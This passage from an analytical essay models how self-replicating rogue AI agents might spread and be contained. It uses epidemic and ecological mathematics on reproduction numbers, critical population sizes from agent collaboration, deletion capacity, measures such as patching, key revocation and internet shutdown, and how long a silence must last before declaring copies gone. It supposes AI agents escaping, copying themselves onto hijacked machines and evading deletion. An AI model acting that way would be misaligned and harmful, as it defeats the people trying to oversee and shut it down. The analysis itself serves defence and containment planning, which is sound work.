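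The infections continued anyway. DiMino (2009), in *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone*, counted 6.5 million infected nodes in December 2009. In 2011 SecurityWeek reported that at least four million internet addresses a day were still trying to reach the worm's servers, which it estimated represented about two million PCs. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million infected machines after six years. These counts are only roughly comparable, because one machine can appear under several addresses. The security firm Trend Micro used a different measure and recorded over 2.5 million successful infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*.

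Asghari and colleagues analysed records from 62 countries. Infections in a typical country peaked around the end of 2010, about two years after the fix became available, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by a median of 37% a year. At that rate, the number of infected machines would take about 30 years to fall from a million to one. Several countries had set up national centres to notify owners and help them clean their machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the rate of decline.

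Internet providers may have ignored Conficker infections because the worm no longer received instructions. If so, Conficker is a poor guide to how quickly people would remove copies they considered dangerous. But the uncleaned machines remained open to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records.

Infected machines elsewhere were a reservoir that could reinfect a company after it had cleaned its own network, and this was a major problem for some firms. The case also shows the limits of the models used here. Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models and abandoned them, partly because constant rates are a doubtful assumption over six years and partly because different combinations of rates fitted some countries' data equally well.

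### Whether small restarts matter

A reservoir may be tolerable if people end every restart while it is still small. R mostly determines whether they can. The table assumes that rates are constant and that each restart begins with one copy.

| R | Average copies per restart | Chance that 10 run at once | Chance that 100 run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | negligible |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 in 50 | less than 1 in a trillion |
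| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 340,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 3,200 |

With one restart a week, people would have to delete about 208 copies a year at R = 0.75 and about 1,040 at R = 0.95. At an R of 0.75 or less, a permanent team could probably keep up with the deletions, and restarts would almost never grow beyond its control, as long as F stayed at about one a week. If F doubled every year while R stayed at 0.75, the same team would have to delete more than 6,000 copies in the year after the fifth doubling.

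This is acceptable only if a single copy can do little damage. Suppose each copy had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, as in Wang's example of agents with authority. The 208 copies would then have a 19% chance of causing at least one catastrophe each year, even though no outbreak grew.

Repeated restarts also give variants more chances to arise. In the earlier example, 100 escapes at R = 0.8 had an 18% chance of producing a variant with R = 2 that took hold. At one restart a week, there would be 100 restarts in less than two years, and the chance would rise to about 65% after ten years.

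People who restart agents on purpose can choose a better model or fix whatever led to the last deletion, so they don't have to wait for a chance variant. If one restart in 50 used an agent with an R of 2, weekly restarts would produce a growing outbreak about once every two years.

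## When the threshold depends on how many copies there are

In the simple model, R is the same for ten copies as for ten thousand. In practice, R may depend on the number of copies. It rises with that number if copies help one another or if a large outbreak overwhelms the people deleting them, and falls if a large number of copies is easier to notice or runs short of hosts.

### Copies that work together

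For independent copies, the success rate of an attempt has to exceed μ/κ, however many copies there are. Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that all N copies work on one shared attempt per round, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success lets every copy start κ new ones on average, so it adds κN copies. The population loses a fraction μ of its members in the same round, so

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

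The required success rate is still μ/κ, but now a large group may reach it when a small group of identical agents does not.

To work out how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Each further step multiplies the work by a constant factor and solves a constant share of the cases that still fail. The failure rate therefore falls as a power of the work done. If useful work is proportional to the number of copies,

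p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−g),

where p₀ is the success rate measured with N₀ copies and g is the "collaboration gain". Doubling the number of copies multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−g). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical number:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/g).

A population with a strong Allee effect shrinks when it is below a critical number and grows when it is above it. The effect is named after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in water containing colloidal silver when they were in a group than when they were alone. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* explains that in a weak Allee effect, growth per head also rises with numbers but stays positive even in very small populations, so there is no critical number.

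In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and g is 0.035. The critical number is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. If a round lasts half a day and κ is 1, as in the running example, losing 20% of copies per round means that a copy lasts 2.5 days on average.

| Copies | Success rate | R | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 | halves every 3.5 days |
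| 100 | 16% | 0.78 | halves every 8 days |
| 463 | 20% | 1 | level |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.11 | doubles every 16 days |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 | doubles every 4 days |

The last column gives the rate at that population size, and the rate changes as the population grows or shrinks. A laboratory that tested up to 16 agents would measure an R of 0.5 and might reasonably conclude that the model was safe.

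The critical number is extremely sensitive to the inputs:

| Collaboration gain g | 20% success needed | 25% needed | 30% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1,800 | 24,000 | 370,000 |
| 0.035 | 463 | 2,900 | 21,000 |
| 0.07 | 86 | 220 | 580 |

Doubling the gain from 0.035 to 0.07 cuts the critical number from 463 to 86. Moving across a row shows the effect of deletion, because the required success rate is proportional to μ. At a gain of 0.035, removing copies 25% faster raises the critical number about sixfold, while removing them 25% more slowly lowers it from 463 to about 82 and reduces the required rate to 15%.

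A critical number would also make a single large sweep more useful. In the simple model with R above 1, a sweep that misses some copies only delays growth. With a critical number of 463, a sweep that cut 1,000 copies to 300 would put the population into decline. *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* describes a similar hope that an invasive species might die out without further intervention once its density falls below the threshold. With AI copies, people would still have to keep up ordinary deletion, because the threshold depends on it.

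### What the critical number assumes

The least certain assumption is probably that one shared success adds copies in proportion to N. This could happen if the copies found a flaw that they could all use on different machines. But suppose a success opened only 16 hosts, however many copies there were. Sixteen copies would gain an average of 1.6 per round and lose 3.2, while 463 copies would gain 3.2 and lose 93. Larger populations would have greater net losses, and there would be no critical number.

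Sharing one attempt also makes the outcome much more variable. With κ = 1 and 20% losses, the population grows by 80% in a successful round and shrinks by 20% in a failed one. At 463 copies, one round in five succeeds, so the expected number of copies stays level, but only because a few populations with a run of early successes become very large. One success and four failures leave 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 74%, of the original number. For a typical population to grow, the success rate would have to exceed about 27.5%, which takes roughly 7,800 copies.

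Crawley and Tanaka also hold the loss fraction constant and assume that hosts don't run short. They point out that both μ and κ could instead vary with N. In an appendix, they relax the assumption that useful work is proportional to the number of copies:

| How useful work grows | Critical number | Condition for any growth |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to N | 463 | gain above 0 |
| As N^0.72, because copies duplicate effort | 1,714 | gain above 0 |
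| Levels off, because of a bottleneck | 550 | gain above 0.026 |
| Peaks at 1,500 copies, then falls | 761 | gain above 0.033 |

In the last case growth stops again at 2,610 copies, and larger populations shrink back to that level.

### What experiments show about large teams

The published cybersecurity data in Crawley and Tanaka's paper cover only teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on producing working exploits for known software flaws, at five levels of reasoning effort. The fitted gains range from 0.025 to 0.069. In the example, the smallest gain would put the critical number at about 1,800 and the largest would put it at 88. Two of the five gains are too small for any growth if useful work peaks at 1,500 copies. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a consistency check, because many other curves would pass through three points. The test also doesn't measure whether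 agents can start further agents.

Software tasks provide data on larger teams. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours, with no central coordinator. On the five hardest tasks in a benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one of those tasks, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. If the share of tests passed can stand in for the chance of success, the gain is about 0.026 across the five tasks and 0.056 on the single task. On that task, the gain was 0.061 up to 128 agents and 0.042 from 128 to 1,024, so each doubling helped less beyond 128 agents.

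Other experiments found that large teams did worse. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks. Scores fell on all four when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that performance rises and then falls as agents are added, because the agents repeat information and follow conflicting lines of reasoning.

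Agents that confer also tend to become alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) calculate that a team of N agents is worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' answers. This value can never exceed 1/ρ. When up to 30 agents debated difficult questions, that ceiling was between 1.2 and 1.8. The population in Crawley and Tanaka's example needs 29 times the useful work of 16 agents, which would be impossible under a ceiling like that. But Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments mostly used small models answering set questions, where there is little work to divide. Agents searching many machines for a way in can divide the work much more easily.

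The decline in large teams may not help defenders much, because copies don't have to work in one team. Wang and colleagues found that ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On a browser-exploitation task, the best of ten such teams scored 17% higher than the best of 100 agents working alone. Suppose 48 copies split into three groups of 16, each group had a 10% chance of success, and the groups shared whatever they found. If the groups failed independently, at least one would succeed 27% of the time, and 48 copies would be enough for growth. Crawley and Tanaka's formula gives 48 copies only a 13% chance. Their lower figure is more realistic if a well-defended target that stops one group would also stop the others.

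Together, the experiments make it likely that agents gain something from collaborating, at least in groups of up to a few dozen. They don't show whether that gain continues far enough to create a critical number.

### Testing populations before deploying them

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which a developer gradually increases the number of agents in a controlled environment and measures how their abilities change. The developer would then keep deployments below the estimated critical number. It would repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, since more capable agents need fewer partners. They point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, hundreds of times more than in the published cybersecurity tests.

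They also propose "ecological red teaming". Red teaming means trying to provoke dangerous behaviour to find it before release. Existing red-team tests on groups of agents keep the group's size fixed. Ecological tests would examine whether the group can enlarge itself, by measuring how p changes with N, how many agents the captured resources can support and how quickly people shut down unauthorised agents.

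Such tests would be expensive. In the example, 64 agents would succeed about 14% of the time if the gain were 0.035 and 18% if it were 0.07. Telling the two gains apart reliably would take roughly 600 trials with 64 agents each, even if the developer already knew the exact success rate for 16 agents. The tests could also be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

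A developer can measure p(N) in a laboratory, but μ depends on defenders elsewhere. A limit on authorised agents also doesn't bind anyone who releases an open-weight model, so population pacing seems most useful against escapes from a developer's own large deployments. Because small errors in g and μ change the critical number so much, a developer would need to stay far below the estimate.

### When people run out of capacity

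A critical number can arise even if copies never cooperate. Suppose β is 0.5 a day and people normally delete each copy within a day on average, so R is 0.5. They can delete at most 1,000 copies a day. They keep up with the usual speed until 1,000 copies are running. Beyond that, copies have to wait, but the number still falls as long as fewer than 1,000 new copies start each day. That limit comes at

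N = 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 copies.

Starting from 1,900 copies, the number falls to about 300 in a week. If there are 2,100 at the start, it rises to about 5,300 in one week and 112,000 in two, even though the same people are working just as hard. Above 1,000 copies, R is βN/1,000, so it is 1 at 2,000 copies and 2 at 4,000.

*Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* lists a similar cause of Allee effects in nature. Predators can eat only a limited amount, so each animal is safer when there are many others.

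Adding staff helps much less than discovering the copies early. If nobody deletes any copies before discovery, one copy becomes 2,000 in about 15 days. Doubling the team's capacity raises the tipping point from 2,000 copies to 4,000, but the number of copies reaches 4,000 only 1.4 days later. If fatigue cut the team to 600 deletions a day, people would lose control above 1,200 copies. New arrivals from a reservoir also use up capacity, so 200 arrivals a day would lower the tipping point from 2,000 to 1,600.

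During the COVID-19 pandemic, Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, which modelled a country of 80 million where health workers could trace only a limited number of contacts a day. They simulated about 4,000 undetected infections arriving within a short period, as might happen when people return from holiday. The country regained control if tracing could keep up with 718 detected cases a day, but lost it if the limit was 470. Smaller influxes every six weeks also caused a loss of control, because cases had not fallen far enough before the next one.

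The transition can be abrupt. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues, 2021) simulated an epidemic in a population of ten million where health workers could test 1,000 people a day. Testing and quarantine stopped the outbreak if the reproduction number without them was below about 2.5. Just above that value, about half the population eventually caught the disease. Once cases exceeded the testing limit, they grew faster than exponentially because R was rising. In the deletion example, the growth rate also rises, from zero at 2,000 copies towards 0.5 a day.

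A fixed daily limit describes human investigators better than it describes automatic deletion, where one command may remove every copy on a provider's machines.

### When large numbers hold copies back

A large outbreak may also attract more attention. After the first few cases, investigators may recognise the signs of a copy sooner, and more organisations may join the search. In this case δ rises with N. The copying rate β also falls as hosts fill up.

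A curve of growth per copy against the number of copies can show the effects together. Suppose copies collaborate as in Crawley and Tanaka's example and there are 100,000 hosts. While fewer than 1,000 copies are running, people remove each one after 2.5 days on average. At 1,000, people become alarmed and cut the average to 1.25 days, but they can delete at most 1,000 copies a day.

| Copies running | β (per day) | δ (per day) | Growth (per day) | Where numbers go |
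|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.40 | −0.09 | towards zero |
| 700 | 0.42 | 0.40 | +0.02 | up to 1,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.46 | 0.67 | −0.21 | down to 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.49 | 0.33 | +0.15 | up to about 98,500 |
| 50,000 | 0.32 | 0.02 | +0.30 | up to about 98,500 |

The curve starts below zero and rises above it at about 480 copies, where collaboration becomes strong enough for the population to grow. It drops below zero at 1,000, when people respond to the alarm, and rises above it again at about 2,100, when they can no longer keep up. It falls below zero again at about 98,500, when almost every host is taken. The crossings at 480 and 2,100 are tipping points, because a population near either one moves away from it. The population settles at 1,000 or 98,500.

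People could easily mistake the steady level of 1,000 copies for successful containment. The count would stay there as long as people relaxed whenever it fell below 1,000. If they instead kept the average life at 1.25 days even below that level, the copies would die out. Otherwise, an influx of about 1,100 copies would be enough to push the outbreak past the second tipping point.

A run of bad days can have the same effect. In Cadotte's example, random conditions either double or halve a population's reproduction, with equal chances in every generation. The population never triples within two generations if the two conditions alternate, but it does half the time if the first condition persists. Near a tipping point, an average removal rate can therefore hide a serious risk if the days when people fall behind come in a row.

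### Lineages that depend on each other

Cadotte also shows that two lineages can each die out alone but grow together. One might obtain passwords that the other needs, while the other supplies computing power. Each copy starts only copies of its own lineage, but it starts more when the other lineage is common. If B thousand copies of the partner are running, each copy leaves

0.75 + 0.75 × B/(1 + B)

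successors on average. Without the partner this is 0.75, and with 1,000 partners it is 1.125. Starting from zero or 1,000 copies of each lineage, the next generation is:

| | No copies of B | 1,000 copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| No copies of A | none | 750 of B |
| 1,000 copies of A | 750 of A | 1,125 of each |

If both lineages start at 1,000 copies, their total rises from 2,000 to about 128,000 in 15 generations. Either lineage alone would shrink to about 13 copies over the same time. Testing each lineage separately would therefore miss the danger, and so would estimating a next-generation matrix from a small outbreak. With few copies of either lineage, that matrix has 0.75 on the diagonal and almost zero elsewhere, so R is about 0.75.

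A lineage grows only while its partner has more than 500 copies. If both lineages start with 250 or fewer copies, both die out. *Ecological theory of mutualism* describes the same kind of threshold in species that decline when their partner becomes too rare.

This dependence affects which copies people should delete. Suppose lineages A and B each have 1,000 running copies, and people can delete 800 copies in one sweep. If they delete 400 from each lineage, 600 of each remain and both lineages keep growing. If they instead delete 800 copies of B, the remaining 200 are too few to sustain A. B recovers to about 300 over the next seven generations, but by then A has fallen below 500, and both lineages die out.

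## Choosing measures and judging whether the spread has ended

In the running example a copy starts 0.5 new copies a day and lasts four days on average, so R is 2. People can bring R down to 1 by halving the copying rate, halving the mean life of a copy or closing half the hosts. But at R = 1 the number of copies only stops growing, so people need a lower R, such as 0.75, to end the spread in a reasonable time.

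| Change | Needed for R = 1 | Needed for R = 0.75 | Time for 1,000 copies to fall to an expected one at R = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower copying | One new copy every 4 days | One every 5.3 days | 111 days |
| Faster deletion | Mean life of 2 days | 1.5 days | 41 days |
| Fewer open hosts | 50% closed | 62.5% closed | 111 days |

People delete about 4,000 copies in all three cases. With faster deletion, they reach that total in little more than a third of the time, and the copies run for a combined 6,000 days instead of 16,000. If the harm depends on how long copies run, judging faster deletion only by its effect on R underestimates its benefit.

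The effects of measures that act on different terms of R multiply if the measures work separately. If R starts at 2, cutting the copying rate, the mean life and the number of open hosts by 30% each lowers it to 2 × 0.7³, or 0.69. A single measure would have to cut its term by more than half to bring R below 1. Two measures that block the same copying attempts achieve less together than multiplying their effects would predict.

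### What each measure changes

| Measure | Term it changes | Who can take it | Cost to others | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Fewer open hosts, and no reinfection after deletion | Software makers and machine owners | Interruptions, and updates that break other software | Owners who never patch, and agents that find another flaw |
| Tracing from a found copy | Higher δ for its relatives | Host owners, network operators, police | Investigators read other people's records | Missing records, or copying that outpaces the investigation |
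| Revoking accounts and keys | Higher δ and lower β for copies that rely on them | The company that issued them | Legitimate users of the same account lose access | Copies with their own weights and machines |
| Identity checks on rented computing | Lower β and fewer open hosts | Computing providers, if governments require it | Paperwork and less privacy for every customer | Lax providers, helpers who rent for an agent, and hijacked machines |
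| Withdrawing weights from public sites | Fewer restarts, and sometimes lower β | The sites and the developers | Researchers and businesses lose the model | Files that people have already downloaded |
| Automated clean-up | Higher δ | Providers, security firms, police with legal authority | Mistaken deletions on other people's machines | Copies that the software doesn't recognise |

### Patching and the vaccination rule

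The vaccination rule, 1 − 1/R, gives the 50% in the first table. It assumes that a failed attempt on a closed host takes an agent as long as a successful attempt on an open one. If an agent instead needs two days to take over an open host but only 2.4 hours to recognize a closed one, closing half the hosts adds an average of one short check per new copy and lowers R only from 2 to 1.9. Owners would have to close about 95% of hosts to bring R down to 1.

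Owners also have to patch a larger share of hosts if the patch works only some of the time. If it stops 60% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, they have to patch 83% of hosts to bring R down to 1. If it stops fewer than half, R stays above 1 even when every host has the patch.

Patching is most clearly worthwhile on hosts that people have just cleared. In the SIS example, the number of copies levelled off at 500 because cleared hosts were immediately open again. If people then started patching each host as they cleared it, the number would begin to fall at once, because each copy was only just replacing itself and the supply of open hosts would now be shrinking.

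### Tracing from one copy to others

When investigators find a copy on a host, they can use the host's records to trace the copy that made it and the copies it made, much as health workers use a patient's list of contacts to find other patients.

Suppose every copy would run for exactly L = 4 days before people found it by other means. At that point it has two successors on average, and they are two days old on average. If investigators delete them the same day, those successors will have made one new copy each on average instead of two. Investigators can then follow the successors' own records. If they manage to trace a share t of each copy's successors, the average number of further copies that they still have to find independently, for each one found that way, is

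((1 − t)/t)(e^(βtL) − 1).

Without tracing, this number is 2. Tracing half of all successors lowers it only to 1.7, and lowering it to 1 requires tracing about 80%. Any delay between finding a copy and deleting its successors raises the share that must be traced. Tracing alone is therefore unlikely to stop this spread, but it could make up the difference if other measures fall slightly short.

Tracing a copy back to its parent may find more copies than tracing forward to its successors, because the copies that reproduce most are the parents of a disproportionate share of all copies. With constant rates and R = 2, a copy has on average two successors and four siblings. It would have about seven siblings if successors were as unequally distributed as in the Kimi-K2.6 runs described earlier (k = 0.37). Some of these siblings will already have stopped.

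Tracing also helps establish who released the first copy. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution was a key need because the international response depended on it.

### Accounts, rented computers and public weights

Crawley and Tanaka list several ways agents could increase their numbers: running more agents on stolen keys, installing an open-weight model on hijacked machines, moving their own weights to an outside server, or recruiting agents that are already running. Revoking keys is a reliable defence only against the first. If half the copies depended on accounts that a company could close within a day, and the rest still lasted four days, the mean life would be 2.5 days and R would be 1.25. Two thirds of copies would have to depend on such accounts for R to fall to 1.

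AI safety researchers disagree about whether people can stop rogue agents from renting computing power. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* quotes a sceptic who expects such agents to live "at the fringes of human society", constantly fighting off attempts to shut them down. On this view, it is hard to stop agents from making money through crime but fairly easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. Agents that spent millions would also attract the police, as any large criminal organisation does.

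Others argue that too many powerful processors are already in circulation for anyone to track. Some providers ask for little or no identification, agents could pay people to rent or buy machines for them, and some countries might keep looser rules to attract business. They generally accept that governments could shut rogue agents out of most of the supply, but doubt that governments could shut them out of all of it.

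The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose identity checks close 900 of the 1,000 hosts in the SIS example, and the agents quickly find the other 100. R stays at about 2, so the spread continues but levels off at 50 copies instead of 500. Identity checks would bring R below 1 only if they also made agents take much longer to find each new host. They look more promising for limiting an outbreak than for ending one.

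A provider may also be unsure what it is allowed to do. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* asks whether Amazon's cloud staff would have the legal right to shut down a rogue AI if told it was running on their servers. Providers could settle much of this in advance in their terms of service, which would help them delete each copy sooner and leave it less time to copy itself.

Withdrawing weights from public sites mainly reduces the number of restarts. It can also slow running copies that download the model for each new host, which would then have to send the file themselves. The 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's tests takes more than 13 hours to upload over a typical home connection. Adding 13 hours to the two days per copy in the running example would lower R from 2 to about 1.6.

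### Measures with global reach

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the research organisation RAND, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe. The study considers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and AI tools to fight the rogue AI. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

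Nuclear explosions at high altitude would produce an electromagnetic pulse that destroys hosts along with the copies on them. A strong pulse covers a fairly small area, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can know how much equipment would survive until someone tries it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the damage to power grids could hurt people more than the AI.

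An internet shutdown would lower β. Vermeer considers three ways to bring one about:

- Withdrawing the routes that networks announce to one another would make most of the internet unreachable, but it would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, and most of those are probably outside the United States.
- Disabling the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, looks more practical. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most look-ups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
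- Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

None of these measures would delete any copies, and people would have to organise the deletion without the internet, which could slow it enough to cancel much of the benefit. If a shutdown cut β by 80% but raised the mean life of a copy from four days to 15, R would fall only from 2 to 1.5. R would fall below 1 only if people kept the mean life under ten days.

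Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up computing power, leaving fewer open hosts. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread to find and remove the rogue AI, which would raise δ. It might need as much independence as its target to be effective, and people might then be unable to control it, but it could draw on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. Both tools would have their own reproduction numbers, which people would need a way to bring below 1 afterwards. An off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

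Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. Planning with other countries beforehand would allow faster local and national responses, and prevention matters more because the remedies are poor. Vermeer's scenario is far more extreme than the running example, in which ordinary measures could plausibly be enough.

### Why alternating measures can fail

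Switching between measures because staff are limited can backfire, as Cadotte's example of the two networks showed. Under rule A, each copy of type 1 leaves two copies of type 2, and type 2 leaves none. Under rule B, each copy of type 2 leaves two of type 1, and type 1 leaves none. Either rule alone ends the spread within two generations, but alternating them can double the number of copies every generation.

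Testing each measure separately would miss this. Cadotte gives a stricter test that covers measures used in any order. Each type of copy is given a fixed weight, and under every measure a copy's successors must weigh less in total than the copy itself. If they do, the weighted total falls in every generation, whichever measure people choose next.

Suppose that under one measure a copy on a rented machine leaves, on average, 0.4 copies on rented machines and 0.2 on hijacked ones, while a copy on a hijacked machine leaves 1.2 and 0.2. If each copy on a hijacked machine counts as two and each copy on a rented machine as one, the successors of a copy on a hijacked machine count as 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, down from 2. The successors of a copy on a rented machine count as 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, down from 1. The weighted total therefore falls by a fifth per generation on average, even though a copy on a hijacked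 machine leaves 1.4 successors. If the total also falls by at least a fifth under every other measure, using the same weights, people can switch between measures in any order and it will still shrink at least that fast on average.

No weights pass this test for rules A and B, because a copy of each type would have to weigh more than two of the other. A population can still shrink when the test fails. For example, Cadotte's minimum of two generations between switches guaranteed a decline under a related pair of rules that let every copy leave some successors of both types. Using both measures at once is safer where people have the resources, because neither type would then leave any successors.

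### How long a silence has to last

When people stop finding copies, either none are left or the search is missing them. Suppose one copy has survived and people have a 5% chance of noticing it each day. The chance that they notice nothing for n days is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% after 59 days.

This is the chance of silence if a copy has survived. People want to know how likely it is that a copy has survived, given the silence, which also depends on how likely survival seemed at the start. If survival seemed 50% likely at the start, its probability falls to just under 5% after 59 silent days. If it seemed 90% likely, the probability is still about 30% after 59 days and takes 101 days to fall below 5%.

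A survivor that copies itself is easier to detect, because each new copy adds another chance of notice. If β = 0.5 and nothing is deleted, the chance that the survivor and its copies all go unnoticed for ten days is less than 5%. A copy that keeps running without multiplying requires a longer wait. If its chance of being noticed is only 0.5% a day, it takes 598 days to reach the same 5% threshold, so people should base the wait on the kind of running copy that is hardest to find. No wait can rule out a dormant copy, because it gives no sign, so people can only find one by examining disks.

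Health authorities often wait a fixed time before declaring an outbreak over. Under World Health Organization guidance, the end of an Ebola outbreak can be declared 42 days after the last known patient recovers or is safely buried, if no new cases appear. This is twice the longest incubation period. According to *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities*, the reasoning is that surveillance is unlikely to miss two generations of cases in a row, but the rule ignores the reproduction number and the share of cases found. If each generation consisted of one case, health workers would miss two in a row 4% of the time if they found 80% of cases, and 36% of the time if they found 40%.

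Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, concluded from simulations that 42 days is too short a wait before declaring an Ebola outbreak over when cases go unreported. In 2015 and 2016, Liberia declared its outbreak over on three occasions before it had ended. Djaafara and colleagues recommend a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient's symptoms began, then 90 days of intensified surveillance before the official declaration. In most of their scenarios, this gives more than 95% confidence that the outbreak has ended.

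Good tracing can justify a shorter wait before declaring an outbreak over. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* suggests that this was true of the Ebola outbreak in Likati, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But immediately before the second case occurred, the same method gave a 96% chance that the outbreak was over. The second case may have been bad luck, or the assumptions about transmission may have been wrong.

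Ebola is easier to detect than hidden copies, since most patients become visibly ill. In the running example, two generations last about eight days, and a single surviving copy with a 5% chance of being noticed each day would have a 66% chance of going unnoticed for that long. Polio is a closer comparison for hidden copies, because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. In *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, Eichner and Dietz (1996) simulated polio in a population of 200,000. After two years without a paralysed patient, the chance that the virus was still circulating could be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to be 95% certain that the virus had gone, and even after five years the chance that it was still circulating could be between 0.1% and 1%.

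Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, estimated that Nigeria's surveillance from 2014 to 2016 had a 5% to 9% chance per month of detecting wild poliovirus at a low level. After 23 months without a detection, their model gave an 85% chance that the virus was gone. A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. At a 7% chance of detection per month, the chance of detecting nothing for 23 months with the virus present is 0.93²³, or 19%. Starting from even odds, this leaves an 84% chance that the virus was gone.

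The virus had survived, and it reappeared in July 2016 in Borno, a state where conflict had kept health workers out of some areas. Genetic evidence suggested that it had been spreading undetected for a long time. Surveillance had appeared to be working well because most districts were reporting suspected cases at well above the target rate. A search for AI copies could fail in the same way if it covered company networks thoroughly but barely reached the networks where copies had survived. In August 2020, when officials certified that transmission had stopped, the model gave a 98% probability that the virus was gone.

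All these waits depend on the daily chance that searchers notice a copy, which needs its own evidence. Nightingale and colleagues judged the quality of sewage samples partly by how often laboratories found other, common viruses in them. Similarly, a team searching for copies could place harmless test programs on hosts and count how many the searchers noticed each day. Such tests would overestimate the chance if real copies were harder to notice than the test programs.

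New copies arriving from a reservoir limit how certain people can be that the spread has ended. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that a new copy arrives, and any copy present stays until someone notices it. If the chance of noticing it is 5% a day, the chance that a copy is present never falls below about 0.1/5, or 2%, however long people go without noticing one. If the chance of an arrival is 1% a day, the minimum is about 20%. A two-stage declaration like the one Djaafara and colleagues propose for Ebola seems sensible here too, with monitoring that continues for as long as the reservoir exists.

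### Quantities to estimate, in order

1. The number of running copies, with one definition of a copy throughout.
2. The copying rate under real conditions, including failed attempts and the search for hosts.
3. The mean life of a copy, including copies that people haven't found yet.
4. R and the growth rate, with a range for each.
5. The share of new copies that are hidden, how long they last and which copies start them.
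6. The number of new arrivals per week from stored copies, escapes and deliberate releases.
7. The number of copies people can delete per day, and the outbreak size at which they would fall behind.
8. The effect of each available measure on these figures, alone and together with the others.
9. The daily chance of noticing a surviving copy of the kind that is hardest to find.
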